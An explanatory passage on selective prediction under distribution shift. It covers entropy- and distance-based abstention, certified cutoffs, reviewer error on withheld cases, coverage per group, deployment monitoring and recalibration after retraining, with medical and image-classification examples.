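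For numerical predictions, a system can give a wider prediction interval instead of withholding the answer. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that such intervals may contain the true value at the stated rate and still be too wide to guide a decision. In that case, the system still needs a way to abstain.

### Withholding by the predictor's confidence

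A system can also withhold answers when the predictor itself is uncertain. For a predicted risk p, one measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

*ECG-guided non-invasive estimation of pulmonary congestion in patients with heart failure* (Raghu, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2023) describes HFNet, a neural network that estimates from an electrocardiogram, age and sex whether the pressure in the left side of a patient's heart is too high. Raghu and colleagues flagged a prediction as doubtful if its entropy was above the 90th percentile in the development data.

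| Test patients | AUC, all | AUC below the cutoff | AUC above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Second hospital | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The AUC of 0.50 doesn't show that HFNet's predictions were wrong. High entropy means the predicted risks are all close to 50%, so they give little basis for ranking patients. If the predicted risks were spread evenly between 45% and 55% and were all correct, the expected AUC would be only 0.53.

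Withholding these predictions can still be sensible, because a risk near 50% gives a doctor little help. At the original hospital, with the threshold set to detect 80% of patients with high pressure, withholding these predictions raised the share of patients without high pressure whom HFNet correctly cleared from 72% to 83%. At the second hospital, the share rose from 82% to 89%.

A predictor's confidence and a patient's similarity to the training data help detect different problems. A patient who resembles those in the training data may still be hard to predict because similar patients have had different outcomes. The predictor's confidence can reveal this, but distance from the training data can't. Distance is the more useful warning when a patient is unlike the training data, because the predictor may then be confident and wrong.

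| Group | Cases | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar, confident | 840 | 21 |
| Similar, uncertain | 60 | 18 |
| Dissimilar, confident | 60 | 18 |
| Dissimilar, uncertain | 40 | 20 |

Withholding all dissimilar cases leaves 39 mistakes in 900 answers, or 4.3%. Withholding all uncertain cases gives the same result. Withholding cases that are either dissimilar or uncertain leaves 21 mistakes in 840 answers, or 2.5%. Part of this improvement comes from the lower coverage, so a fair comparison would use the same coverage for each rule. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) compares rules for image classifiers this way, plotting error against coverage on shifted data.

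Researchers estimated classifiers' accuracy on shifted, unlabeled images in 13 image-classification tasks. They counted a prediction as probably correct only if the classifier was confident enough and the image's internal features were close enough to those of its 25 nearest training images. Adding the distance requirement, with a separate cutoff for each class, reduced the error of the accuracy estimates by a median of 30%. This suggests that distance provides information that confidence doesn't, but the researchers did not use the rule to decide which answers to withhold.

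Saeed and colleagues left distance out of the score that predicts mistakes because a score fitted on only two kinds of shifted data would usually treat distance as a sign of error. That pattern fails when distant inputs are easy, or when the model gives confident wrong answers to questions that look familiar. They instead used distance to choose among several certified cutoffs, with a stricter one for inputs that matched no known type of data, but this made little difference to the results.

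A tester can also certify two cutoffs together. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested pairs of cutoffs on CIFAR-10 photographs. One cutoff determined which images to reject as foreign, and the other determined which labels to return for each accepted image. They required the system to reject at most 5% of familiar images and to include the correct label for 99% of the accepted ones. The chosen pairs met both targets about as often as promised and rejected over 99% of foreign photographs from ImageNet. But the guarantee covered only familiar images, so the system could have accepted images from a different foreign collection.

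### Who handles the withheld cases

A withheld case still needs a decision. The overall error of the system is

coverage × error of accepted answers + (1 − coverage) × error of reviewers on withheld cases

In the ten-decile example, the overall error is 0.056 if the predictor answers every case. If reviewers take over the tenth decile and get 25% of its cases wrong, the overall error rises to 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.061. Cases that are hard for the predictor may be hard for people too, so the tester should measure the reviewers' error on the withheld cases rather than on ordinary ones.

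The limit may also withhold a larger share of cases from one group than from another. Suppose a clinic has 900 patients from a group that is well represented in the training data and 100 from one that isn't. If 5% of the first group and 40% of the second lie beyond the limit, overall coverage is 91.5%, but the smaller group's coverage is 60%. The developer should therefore report coverage for each group and hospital. In the heart-valve study, the same cutoff would create much more extra work at the three hospitals with many patients beyond it than at the other two.

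If a group loses much of its coverage, collecting training data from that group is a better long-term solution than withholding its predictions. Loosening the limit for the group would give it more predictions, but also more wrong ones.

### Monitoring after deployment

Staff can track the share of inputs beyond the limit without waiting for outcomes. If the usual share is 10% and 200 inputs arrive each week, about 20 should be beyond the limit. A weekly count of 33 or more is over three standard deviations above that, which is a good reason to investigate.

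This check misses changes that don't affect similarity. Saeed and colleagues also compared how often a model predicted each label in its latest 50 answers with its earlier rate. This comparison detected 95% to 99% of shifts in the frequency of the correct labels, which checks based on confidence and internal features had missed. After an alarm, their system switches to its stricter cutoff.

Staff need labelled cases to tell whether the error has changed. They should label a random sample of accepted cases, because labels from withheld cases alone provide no evidence about the answers people use. The system should also store the predictor's answers to withheld cases without showing them, so that staff can check whether the limit is too strict when the true outcomes arrive.

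*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a test that raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the running error since deployment exceeds the original error plus a tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise looks for shifts that noticeably worsen performance, since a change in the inputs can be harmless.

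The bound has to remain valid however often staff check it. If they ran an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate on new cases every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A running average also reacts slowly. If the error is 4% for the first 1,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 20%, the running average takes about 143 more cases to pass 6%. A separate average over recent cases would show the jump sooner.

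*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tests every candidate cutoff, not only the one in use. When the current cutoff no longer meets the error limit, staff can see whether a stricter one still does. The paper also mentions an argument that an effective model changes the world it operates in, so some shift is a sign of success. This makes the labels harder to interpret. If doctors treat a patient because the model predicted a high risk of death, and the patient survives, the prediction may look wrong even though it was useful.

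### Resetting the limit after retraining

Retraining changes both the predictor's errors and the training data that define similarity, so the old cutoff no longer has a clear meaning. The tester needs to recompute the scores, draw a new error curve and certify a new limit. Saeed and colleagues do this after each update. They accept an update only if it significantly improves accuracy on new data and lowers accuracy on old data by no more than five percentage points. They also cite work on repeated retraining in which statistical guarantees failed before accuracy fell, so stable accuracy doesn't show that the old limit still works.

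Developers will often want to add the labelled withheld cases to the training data. Those cases can then no longer be used to set the limit, because the new predictor was trained on their outcomes. Developers should reserve some of the labelled cases for calibration before retraining.

Each new limit also adds another risk that the calibration sample is unrepresentative by chance, so a tester who expects to update the limit often can use a higher confidence level each time.

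### Regions without labelled cases

A limit can't guarantee anything about a region where the tester has no labelled cases. With n = 0, the probability of seeing no mistakes is 1 for any error rate, so the upper bound on the error is 100%. Reweighting doesn't help, because there are no cases there to reweight.

Having enough labelled cases matters most at the dissimilar end of the curve. To get 60 labelled cases from the most dissimilar 1% of inputs, a tester would need to label a random sample of about 6,000. Adding extra labelled cases in the tail, as described earlier, requires far less labelling. Without those extra cases, the tester should set the limit where labelled cases become too few, even if the curve is still flat there.

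The predictor may also be untested on some inputs within the limit, because inputs with the same score can be unfamiliar in different ways. Suppose all the labelled patients with a dissimilarity score of 0.5 are unusually old. Children with the same score would fall within the limit even though nobody has tested the predictor on children. Azizmalayeri and colleagues similarly caution that good results on both similar and dissimilar patients at one hospital provide no evidence about shifts beyond that hospital's data. The developer should therefore state, alongside the cutoff, which kinds of inputs the labelled sample contained, and the system should send other kinds for review even when their scores are within the limit.
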